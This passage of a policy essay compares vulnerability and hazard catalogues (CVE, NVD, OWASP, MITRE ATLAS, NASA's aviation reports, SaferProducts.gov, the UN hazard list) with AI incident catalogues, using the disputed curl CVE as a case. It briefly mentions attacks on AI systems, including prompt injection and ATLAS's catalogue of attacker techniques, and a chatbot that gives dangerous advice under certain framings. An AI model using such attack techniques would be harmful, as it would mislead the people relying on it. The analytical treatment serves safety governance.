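MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains CVE. The Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. MITRE leaves most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software companies, open-source projects and groups of researchers. Each CNA assigns numbers and publishes records within its own scope, which is often its own products. There were 450 CNAs in April 2025, according to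 *How the CNA thing is working out* (2025), a post by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl.

Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* quotes a rule that took effect in August 2024, which gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign a number when a researcher finds a flaw in a program. That CNA is often the program's maker. If the maker isn't a CNA, the request can go to MITRE, the numbering authority of last resort. MITRE prefers the maker to ask, but accepts a request from the finder if the maker refuses or nobody can reach it, provided the claim is new and valid.

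It makes sense to let makers go first because they know the code, can tell a security flaw from an ordinary bug, and can prepare a fix before attackers hear of the problem. The risk is that a company will decide its embarrassing flaws are not flaws, so CVE allows appeals. Under what seems to be the 2022 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a dispute moves up through the organisations that supervise the CNA. A council of these supervisors may then take the case, but if it declines, the top supervisor's decision is final. VulDB's *CNA Rules* dates a second version of the policy to July 2025.

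MITRE is also one of the top supervisors, so objections to a number it assigned as a last resort go to MITRE itself.

### The flaw that curl's developers rejected

In July 2019 a user reported that curl mishandled very large numbers in its "retry delay" option, which sets how many seconds the program waits before trying a failed transfer again. curl multiplied the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the result was too big for the computer to store, it wrapped round to a small number, like a car's mileage counter passing its last digit. Stenberg's example works out like this on a 64-bit machine:

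18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds × 1,000 = 18,446,744,073,709,552,000 milliseconds

18,446,744,073,709,552,000 − 2⁶⁴ = 384 milliseconds

If a user told curl to wait about 585 million years before retrying, it would therefore retry in under half a second. (Stenberg's post gives the delay as 384 seconds, but a reader corrected the unit to milliseconds.) The curl team judged this a plain bug, fixed it two days after the report and released the fix that September.

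Four years later, on 22 August 2023, an entry for the same bug appeared in CVE. Its number contains "2020", most likely because somebody reserved it that year. As Stenberg recounts in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), nobody had told the curl project, which learned of the entry three days later from a message to its mailing list. He never found out who filed it.

By then the entry had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, rated "critical". The score came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a NIST service that adds details to CVE entries to help people decide what to fix first. Many other websites copy the NVD, so the score spread quickly.

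In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), Stenberg quotes the NVD team's reply to his complaint, which said that its policy is to assume the worst case where information is missing. The team had scored the bug 9.8 on the assumption that a stranger could exploit it over a network, without an account, and do serious damage to data and services. It lowered the score to 3.3 on the assumption that an attacker already had access to the machine and could cause only a slight disruption. Stenberg was still unhappy because the team had relied partly on Reddit discussions in which, to his knowledge, no curl developer took part.

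MITRE refused to withdraw the entry, replying that the overflow was a valid weakness that could lead to excessive network traffic (curl, *Bogus report filed by anonymous*, 2023). It marked the record "disputed" and added the objections as a note.

Stenberg has the stronger technical argument, because the bug occurs only if someone types an absurd number into their own command. But keeping a disputed record is more defensible than he allows. Copies of the entry were already all over the internet, and anyone who came across the entry's number could now look it up and find that curl's developers rejected it. The severity score did more harm than the record. Assuming the worst makes sense when a missed flaw could be disastrous, but it also let an anonymous filer set off a worldwide alert with one vague sentence. An AI catalogue that rates severity could avoid this by leaving the rating blank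 until it has enough information.

### What curl gained as a numbering authority

curl became a CNA in January 2024, about the 351st by Stenberg's count. In *curl is a CNA* (2024) he explains that nobody can now register a CVE for curl without involving the project, although a person whose claim curl refuses can appeal. He had found it rather problematic that this was basically the only way to keep out bad entries, since it adds administrative work for a small project. A year on, he thought it had probably been worth the trouble, and curl had not yet had to turn down a dubious claim from anyone else.

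The curl project controlled the numbers assigned to its vulnerabilities, but not their severity scores. In December 2024 it published a flaw that it rated "low", and CISA, which had taken over some of the scoring, rated it 9.1. Stenberg (2024) reported in *Daniel's week* that some news sites picked up the higher score.

curl is a favourable case for letting makers number their own flaws. It is an open-source project that had already documented more than 140 of them in detail, and anybody can read its code to check. A company that sells a secret CV-scoring model has less to gain from candour and is much harder to check. One reader of Stenberg's first post objected that if only makers could file CVEs, many flaws would never appear. An AI catalogue that copied the arrangement would need the appeal as well as the maker's right to go first, and a way for people like the rejected chess captain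 to use it without the model in front of them.

### Dependence on one funder

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the existing entries would stay online but MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April. Security teams would then have had no shared name for newly discovered flaws.

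The scare ended after about a day, when CISA used an option in its $57.8 million contract with MITRE to extend it by 11 months, until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. By then, members of CVE's board had announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, which eSecurity Planet says is meant to reduce reliance on a single government sponsor. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched GCVE, which The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes as a decentralised alternative.

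A decentralised register has no single contract that can lapse, but it could give one flaw several numbers, which is the problem CVE was created to solve. Another of Stenberg's readers recalled that HP, IBM, Red Hat and Sun each described the same flaw differently, so system administrators had to work out which notices were duplicates. AI incident catalogues already have this problem because each numbers its entries separately.

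CISA wants to remain in charge of CVE. In its September 2025 statement, *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum*, it warns that private bodies face conflicts of interest and would put shareholders ahead of national security. That concern is fair where the funders also sell products in the catalogue. But a non-profit has no shareholders, and government support carries its own risk, since the government contract for CVE nearly ran out. CISA is also not a neutral judge of who should run CVE.

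CVE's funding now looks safer. Its board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted by CSO (2026). CVE also seems to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to unnamed sources (Brumfield, 2026, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*). A planned amendment to the annual defence bill would go further and write the agency's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

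MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* shows that in late 2026 CISA still sponsored CVE and MITRE still ran its secretariat. The crisis produced possible successors and steadier funding, but not a second funder. So many companies depended on CVE that letting it stop was almost unthinkable, an advantage that AI catalogues lack. If UL Research Institutes withdrew its engineers from the AI Incident Database, it isn't obvious who would replace them within a day.

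### More reports than anyone can analyse

The NVD once aimed to analyse every CVE entry. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. A backlog built up from early 2024. In 2025 the staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

AI has made this worse by helping people find real flaws faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found a measurable change in both the pace of discovery and the types of flaw. CVE had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. At its 2025 pace, the NVD could analyse about 44 per cent of them:

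42,000 ÷ 96,000 ≈ 0.44

AI also makes it easy to invent flaws. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had made up 54 of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The fake CVEs still reached the NVD, and one had a severity score of 10. Somebody can now post dozens of entries about bugs that don't exist, whereas the anonymous filer of 2023 caused curl days of work with a single entry about a real bug.

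In response, NIST has stopped trying to analyse every entry. Since 15 April 2026 the NVD has prioritised some entries, including flaws in critical software and those on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). It still lists the rest but has no immediate plan to analyse them. NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Anyone can email to ask for an analysis, which staff will do if they have time.

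This is a sensible way to allocate limited effort, but it favours software that many organisations use. NIST concedes that a low-priority flaw may still have a significant impact on the systems it affects. An AI catalogue that used the same rule would put a fault in ChatGPT ahead of one in a little-known CV tool, even if the fault in the CV tool did more damage to each person affected.

The NVD has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. The curl project would have welcomed this change in 2023. But when the CNA is also the software's maker, the NVD will often list only the maker's score for its own flaw, unless a user asks NIST for another.

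Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported in August that NIST was asking the public how to adapt the NVD to AI-powered research. A separate US government scheme, Gold Eagle, is meant to coordinate the handling of flaws with the help of AI. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises for the scheme were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

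CISA published its own plan for better CVE records in September. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found that experts supported the plan's aims but had doubts about the details. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said a growing share of records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. As a result, a company's security tools can't easily match a new flaw with the programs the company has installed. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck said CISA could already measure much of what it proposed to measure, but did not publish the results.

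A flood of submissions on CVE's scale would overwhelm the two people who handle them at the AI Incident Database. Requiring a public source gives the database some protection, because a machine-written claim with no news story behind it will be rejected. Dropping that requirement would help people like the captain, whose cases have never been in a newspaper, but the editors would then need another way to spot fabricated reports.

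### The places OWASP reserves for practitioners

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is best known for its Top 10 list of risks to web applications. People can count only the risks they know how to test for, and OWASP faced a version of this problem before AI catalogues did.

For the 2021 edition of the OWASP Top 10, organisations that test software contributed data on more than 500,000 applications. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from these data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. It explains in the introduction that it used the survey because test data describe the past. Researchers need time to discover a new kind of weakness and more time to build tests for it into automated tools, so practitioners may worry about it long before it appears in the data.

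The survey's first choice in 2021 was server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. It was fairly rare in the data but took tenth place because of the survey. The second choice had already qualified through the data, so the other reserved place went to the third, poor logging and monitoring. OWASP kept a role for the survey in its 2025 edition.

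I doubt the same survey would help the captain, because it reaches security professionals and not the people whose data or interviews go missing.

 

AI hazard catalogues could easily adopt this practice from software security. OpenAI keeps a danger off its main list until the company can measure it. A catalogue could reserve a few places for hazards that fail this kind of test but that affected people report repeatedly.

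OWASP's list for applications built on language models, first published in 2023, started without comparable test data. According to its first edition, nearly 500 experts joined the effort and more than 125 contributed actively. They described 43 possible threats in about a month, then cut the list to ten through several rounds of voting. The group was broad but self-selected, and security specialists tend to vote for security problems. Companies that sell protection against those problems can sponsor the project, which gives them an interest in the list much like Trustible's in the AI Incident Database.

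### MITRE's list of attacks on AI

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. It began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and 11 other organisations, among them IBM, Bosch and Nvidia. Outsiders can submit techniques and case studies, and MITRE decides what to publish. The ATLAS incident form is long, so it suits a company's security team better than a member of the public.

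In 2024 MITRE added a scheme in which companies share AI incidents in confidence and receive anonymised reports from others in return. This partly addresses the fear of lawsuits that McGregor blames for companies' silence. But the public can't see what the members learn, so the scheme adds little to an open catalogue. ATLAS also covers only cases that involve an attacker, which excludes the CV tool because nobody attacked it.

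### Numbering AI hazards

CVE has a similar limit, since it covers only weaknesses that somebody could exploit. In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and three colleagues at the software company Red Hat proposed a parallel system for harm that AI models cause without an attack. They define a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design".

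A person who found such a hazard would first report it to the model's maker. If the maker agreed, a central, neutral committee would give the hazard a number, and it would go into a public database. If the maker refused, the person could take the dispute to a panel. Each of the model's users would then learn, through a standard format called HEX, whether the hazard affects their use of the model.

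The weakness is that makers set the scope themselves, in the model's documentation. In one of the paper's examples, the documentation states that a model has no protections, which puts prompt injections (instructions that trick a model into misbehaving) out of scope. The maker would probably close a report about them as invalid, which is reasonable if the model is honestly sold as unprotected. But unlike curl's developers, the CV tool's vendor could also dismiss a real flaw by changing the documentation. It could declare equal treatment of men and women out of scope, and the penalty on the word "women's" would no longer count as a hazard.

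Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want claims of bias to meet a statistical standard, which is hard for individuals to do. Suppose an auditor gives the tool 100 pairs of CVs that differ only in the word "women's", and it marks down the woman's CV in 60 of them. A tool that chose at random would mark down 60 or more in only about 3 per cent of such tests, so the auditor has fairly good evidence of bias. The captain cannot show bias this way with one CV and one rejection.

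If a maker argued that a reporter's examples were unrepresentative, the panel could ask the maker for data, and the panel and the maker would decide together whether the reporter may see the data. At first, members of the numbering committee would also staff the panel. Under the paper's proposal, both bodies should be neutral or represent major vendors and reporters well. The proposal includes no seat for affected people, although the paper says elsewhere that safety hazards call for involving the general public.

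Even a neutral committee would struggle with hazards that depend on context. A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a program, so everyone who ran curl 7.65.2 had the retry bug, and upgrading to 7.66.0 removed it. The CV model's penalty, however, might keep the captain from getting an interview at one employer and have no effect at another, where a recruiter rereads every rejected CV. A careers service might use the same model only to suggest better wording. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recognise that a hazard's severity varies between groups and changes with social norms.

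Context matters for ordinary flaws too, which is why curl's bug could score both 9.8 and 3.3. But engineers could settle most of the argument about curl by asking what an attacker would need to do. For the CV tool, they would have to know how each employer uses the scores. HEX would let a maker record that a hazard affects only some uses, or that safeguards are in place, but the maker may not know whether the recruiter actually rereads the CVs.

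A year later there was still no central committee, so Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Blueprints of Trust* that organisations building AI systems number their own hazards, with identifiers such as ASH-2025-0023. They call this "not an ideal solution" and expect confusion and overlapping numbers, but prefer it to having no identifiers.

The 2025 proposal's worked example is a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The company notices the hazard, numbers it, strengthens its safeguards and lists the change in the system's public documentation, with a link to an incident report that only its own staff can open. This would be a great improvement on how most companies behave. But the proposal drops the committee and offers no new route of appeal, so a CV-tool vendor worried about lawsuits could choose never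 to give a hazard a number.

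## Case histories from aviation, consumer products and disaster planning

Other industries have also dealt with people and companies that would rather keep quiet about failures. American aviation persuaded pilots to report their own mistakes, and an American agency publishes complaints about products even when the manufacturers object. The United Nations instead had to get governments and scientists in many fields to agree on one list of hazards.

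### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early (NASA, 2021). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

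The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, wanted to hear about such near misses. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so a pilot who reported a mistake would be admitting it to the agency that could punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

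The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA does aviation research as well as space research, and it cannot punish pilots. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the agency wanted the reports for its own research on human error. That interest gave NASA a reason to keep pilots' trust. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA says it still pays for the system and NASA still runs it.

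Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff can report hazards as well as incidents to NASA. Its analysts read each report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the names of people and companies, and return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date. NASA says it has received more than 1.4 million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

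The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a mistake in another way, such as from radar, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation in the previous five years. The stamped slip proves that the pilot reported in time.

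McGregor attributes aviation's reporting systems to a blameless culture, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn. The FAA's arrangement is less forgiving, because the violation stays on the pilot's record. Pilots report partly out of self-interest, since a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude is safer reporting it than keeping quiet.

The system received 92,228 reports in 2015, or about 378 per working day (NASA, 2016). It was expected to receive more than 100,000 in 2023 and to send about 243 alerts to people who could fix a hazard (General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023*). That is roughly one alert for every 410 reports. Reading every report takes experienced people, and money has been short. The system's director said in an older InvestigateWest article that its funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts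 reviewed every report within three days, but only 20 per cent of reports led to a call to the reporter, a summary and a place in the public database.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

As with AI incidents, comparing totals from different years can mislead. Reports to NASA rose by 52 per cent between 2020 and 2023, as people went back to flying after the pandemic.

Comparing topics within a single year is no safer, because the protection from penalties affects what pilots choose to report. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows that radar may have recorded it, and has a strong reason to write to NASA. One who briefly nods off, unnoticed, has much less reason. Suppose NASA receives 300 reports about altitude and 100 about fatigue, and that pilots report 60 per cent of altitude mistakes but only 5 per cent of lapses from fatigue (all invented figures):

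altitude mistakes = 300 ÷ 0.60 = 500

lapses from fatigue = 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000

If flight crews sent NASA a third as many reports about fatigue as about altitude mistakes, but were twelve times as likely to report an altitude mistake, fatigue would be four times as common. Nobody, including NASA, knows the real reporting rates, because they depend on events that nobody reported. The reports are still useful for finding hazards, since one clear account of a confusing clearance is enough for an alert, however many other crews it has confused.

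### SaferProducts.gov

NASA publishes what happened but removes companies' names. By contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency for products such as toys and household appliances, names the product and its manufacturer on SaferProducts.gov but not the person who complained.

This was a sharp change from the older law, which required the Commission to notify a manufacturer and let it comment before disclosing information about its product, and to take reasonable steps to ensure the disclosure was accurate and fair. The Commission applied the same requirements to freedom-of-information requests (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2010). A parent could report a collapsing cot to the Commission, but other parents might hear nothing until it published a study or announced a recall.

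In 2008 Congress ordered the Commission to build a public database and exempted consumers' reports from the older procedure. The Commission held a public hearing and a workshop, then issued its final rule in December 2010 (*Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database*). The site opened in March 2011. A report goes through four stages:

1. A consumer, or somebody such as a doctor or a public official, describes the product and the harm, names the manufacturer, gives contact details and agrees to publication.
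2. The Commission sends the report to the manufacturer, within five business days if it can. It leaves out the submitter's name unless the submitter has agreed to share it.
3. The manufacturer may write a comment for publication, point out confidential business information, or claim that the report is materially inaccurate.
4. The Commission publishes the report on the tenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer. A claim of inaccuracy can delay this by up to five days. If the Commission accepts the claim, it corrects or removes the report.

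The site records hazards as well as incidents because the definition quoted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes a "risk of injury, illness, or death". A parent can therefore report a cot with a loose side before any child falls out.

Manufacturers objected that ten days was too short to investigate a product they might never get to examine, that people with no first-hand knowledge, including lawyers, could file reports, and that publication on a government website would make unchecked accusations seem more credible. In February 2011 the House of Representatives voted to deny funding for the database. The database opened anyway, and that August Congress agreed on a compromise that included the extra five days.

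The complaint about unchecked accusations is partly justified. The Commission checks that each report is complete but doesn't investigate it before publishing, and it must display a notice that it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The manufacturer is often best able to spot mistakes and has every reason to look for those that make its product seem worse than it is, but it is unlikely to point out that a report understates the danger.

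### The Company Doe case

In 2011 a company sued to stop the Commission publishing a report that linked its product to an infant's death. The judge let the company sue as "Company Doe" and sealed much of the case file. In 2012 he ruled that the report was misleading and barred the Commission from publishing it.

The Commission dropped its appeal, but three consumer groups continued to challenge the secrecy. In April 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that the public had a right to see the court's records and that the company should not have been allowed to sue anonymously. The ban on publishing the original report remained.

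A company should have some remedy against a misleading report, and this one got it. The secrecy is harder to defend, because for more than two years outsiders could not judge whether the court had stopped a false accusation or had set a standard that few consumers' reports could meet. A federal agency with its own lawyers gave up defending an entry after one defeat, so a small non-profit might well delete one as soon as it receives a solicitor's letter.

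Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Manufacturer comments* (2026), a manufacturer can still respond to any report that names it. But McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the Commission's authority to collect and distribute data on product hazards "remains contested".

The rejected chess captain couldn't use SaferProducts.gov, because a lost interview is not an injury, an illness or a death, and employers buy the CV tool for their own use. A similar site for AI would also have trouble identifying vendors. A parent can usually read the manufacturer's name on a cot, but the captain never saw the tool, so she could not name its vendor unless the employer told her.

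### A worldwide list of hazards

In 2015 the UN's member states adopted the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing losses from disasters. It covers "all hazards" without listing them, and governments kept reporting mostly natural ones. In 2019 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, formed a working group to decide what "all hazards" included.

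The group began with existing glossaries. According to UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020), it went through more than 100 versions of the list between March and December 2019. The list grew from 289 terms in early September to 590 by the end of that month, and the group then cut it to 302. Only three people could update the file.

A hazard stayed on the list only if it could affect a whole community, had measurable limits in space and time, and was something people could take measures against. Measles met these criteria, but the group excluded thunderstorm asthma because it tends to affect individuals and the group knew of no specific way to prevent it. The group also left out climate change, which it classed as an underlying driver of disasters. Expert review missed an error in the table that explains these decisions, which gives the rubella virus as the cause of measles.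 That virus causes rubella, a different disease.

The group consulted more than 500 specialists on a draft. The 61 who sent substantive replies, from 34 countries, suggested over 100 additions and 89 deletions, so even specialists disagreed widely about what belonged. The group had members from the UN's science advisory bodies for Africa, the Arab states, Asia and the Pacific, Europe and the Americas, but it worked only in English. UNDRR admits that this left out regional terms, and that the group had too little expertise on societal hazards such as violence. The list does include some local knowledge, such as dzud, a spell of extreme temperature that Mongolians recognise as a hazard and few people elsewhere have heard of.

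The full descriptions, called Hazard Information Profiles, came out in 2021. A revision in 2025 involved 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations, according to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025). Eight technical teams, one for each type of hazard, drafted the changes, and a steering group approved them. The revision merged duplicates, such as four separate profiles for tsunamis with different causes, and ended with 281 hazards.

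A separate user group could point out missing hazards and unclear wording. Its 18 listed members included officials from Somalia and Vanuatu and academics from Kenya and Nigeria, a wider spread than in most AI catalogues. The organisers had also invited Indigenous communities, youth groups and organisations of disabled people, but most members came from universities, governments and international bodies. The consultation was good by the standards of AI catalogues, but the group could only advise. UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) shows that the technical teams and the steering group made the decisions, so the result is still an expert list.

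### What the list has on technology

PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* lists 50 technological hazards, none of them named for AI, in six clusters: cyber hazards, structural failures, industrial failures, transport accidents, waste and radiation.

An entry for AI would have fitted the 2020 review, which described technological hazards as including emerging technologies that are "relatively untested and subject to unintended uses". The 2025 revision, however, gave less coverage to software that fails without being attacked. The earlier cyber hazards included misconfigured software and outages, but the technical team reorganised those and three others into four new entries, all kinds of attack, such as denial of service and phishing. The CV tool might loosely have counted as misconfiguration, but it now has no obvious place.

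The makeup of the eight-member technical team probably influenced this. Three members came from the UN Environment Programme and two from RINA, an Italian engineering and certification company. The others came from the World Health Organization, the Green Climate Fund and the UN's telecommunications agency. None was listed as working for an AI developer or a group that studies harm from AI. Labs could not control the list because they had no members on the team, but this may also have left nobody to propose hazards from their work.

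Someone could propose an AI hazard in the next revision. The new codes leave room in each cluster, so it could follow phishing (TL0107) as TL0108. But Jacot Des Combes (2025), in *The 2025 Hazard Information Profiles Update*, expected the next revision only "in a couple of years", a pace that suits earthquakes better than AI.

The list's main strength is that officials use it. UNDRR and the International Science Council report that the Maldives drew on it for its 2024–2030 disaster strategy, and that the UN uses the list's hazard names in the databases where countries record their losses. These examples come from the list's publishers, but they are stronger evidence of use than downloads or citations. Governments had already promised to reduce disaster risk and report on their progress, so they needed a common vocabulary. They also pay much of the cost. UNDRR's main core donors are Sweden,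 Norway, Japan, Switzerland and Finland.

### Which of these conditions AI catalogues have

Each of the three catalogues depended on something that its editors could not have supplied by themselves.

| Condition | Where it mattered | AI catalogues in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from penalties | Aviation reports | No equivalent for staff who report a failure |
| A neutral host | Aviation reports | Several, though few take confidential reports |
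| A right of reply on a timetable | SaferProducts.gov | Rare; companies can usually ask for corrections |
| Legal power to publish over objections | SaferProducts.gov | None |
| Public money | All three | Some, mainly for the OECD's monitor |
| Officials committed to using the list | Hazard Information Profiles | Few |

Protection from penalties would be the hardest to copy. The FAA's offer is valuable to pilots because the agency can take away their licences. Nobody licenses AI engineers, so no authority has a comparable penalty to waive. The offer also doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits, which AI companies seem to fear most. A regulator that can fine AI companies could reduce the fine for those that report early, but an injured person could still sue them.

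AI already has neutral hosts for incident reports. The AI Incident Database neither regulates companies nor sells models, but it requires a public source, so an engineer at the CV tool's vendor could not use it to report privately that the tool penalised the word "women's". MITRE's scheme for sharing AI incidents in confidence is closer to NASA's system, but it is for companies, whereas NASA takes reports from individual pilots and mechanics without asking their employers. NASA has also run a reporting scheme for railways, under agreements between the rail regulator and individual companies, so its approach can be used in another industry if employers cooperate.

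A right of reply would be much easier to add. An editor could send a draft entry to the company it names, wait ten business days, and publish the entry with any reply beside it. The AI Incident Database already files companies' public responses with the incidents they concern. Asking for a reply by a fixed deadline would be fairer to companies and could bring in technical facts that the person harmed does not have. But a volunteer catalogue cannot give itself a legal duty to publish when the company objects, or a government to defend the entry in court.

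A publicly funded catalogue doesn't need money from the companies it covers, but it depends on politicians for its budget. The aviation system went years without a funding increase, and SaferProducts.gov nearly lost its funding before it opened. USAID, the American aid agency that helped to pay for the 2020 hazard review, closed in 2025. Funding shared by several governments, as with the UN's list, is safer than funding from one.

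Some of these conditions also conflict. NASA earns trust by removing the company's name, while SaferProducts.gov is useful to shoppers because it publishes the name, and a single public entry can't do both. The vendor's engineer would need the company's name removed, while the rejected captain would need it published. To serve both, a catalogue would need a confidential channel for warning other vendors about the fault and a separate public channel that names the tool and gives its vendor ten days to answer.
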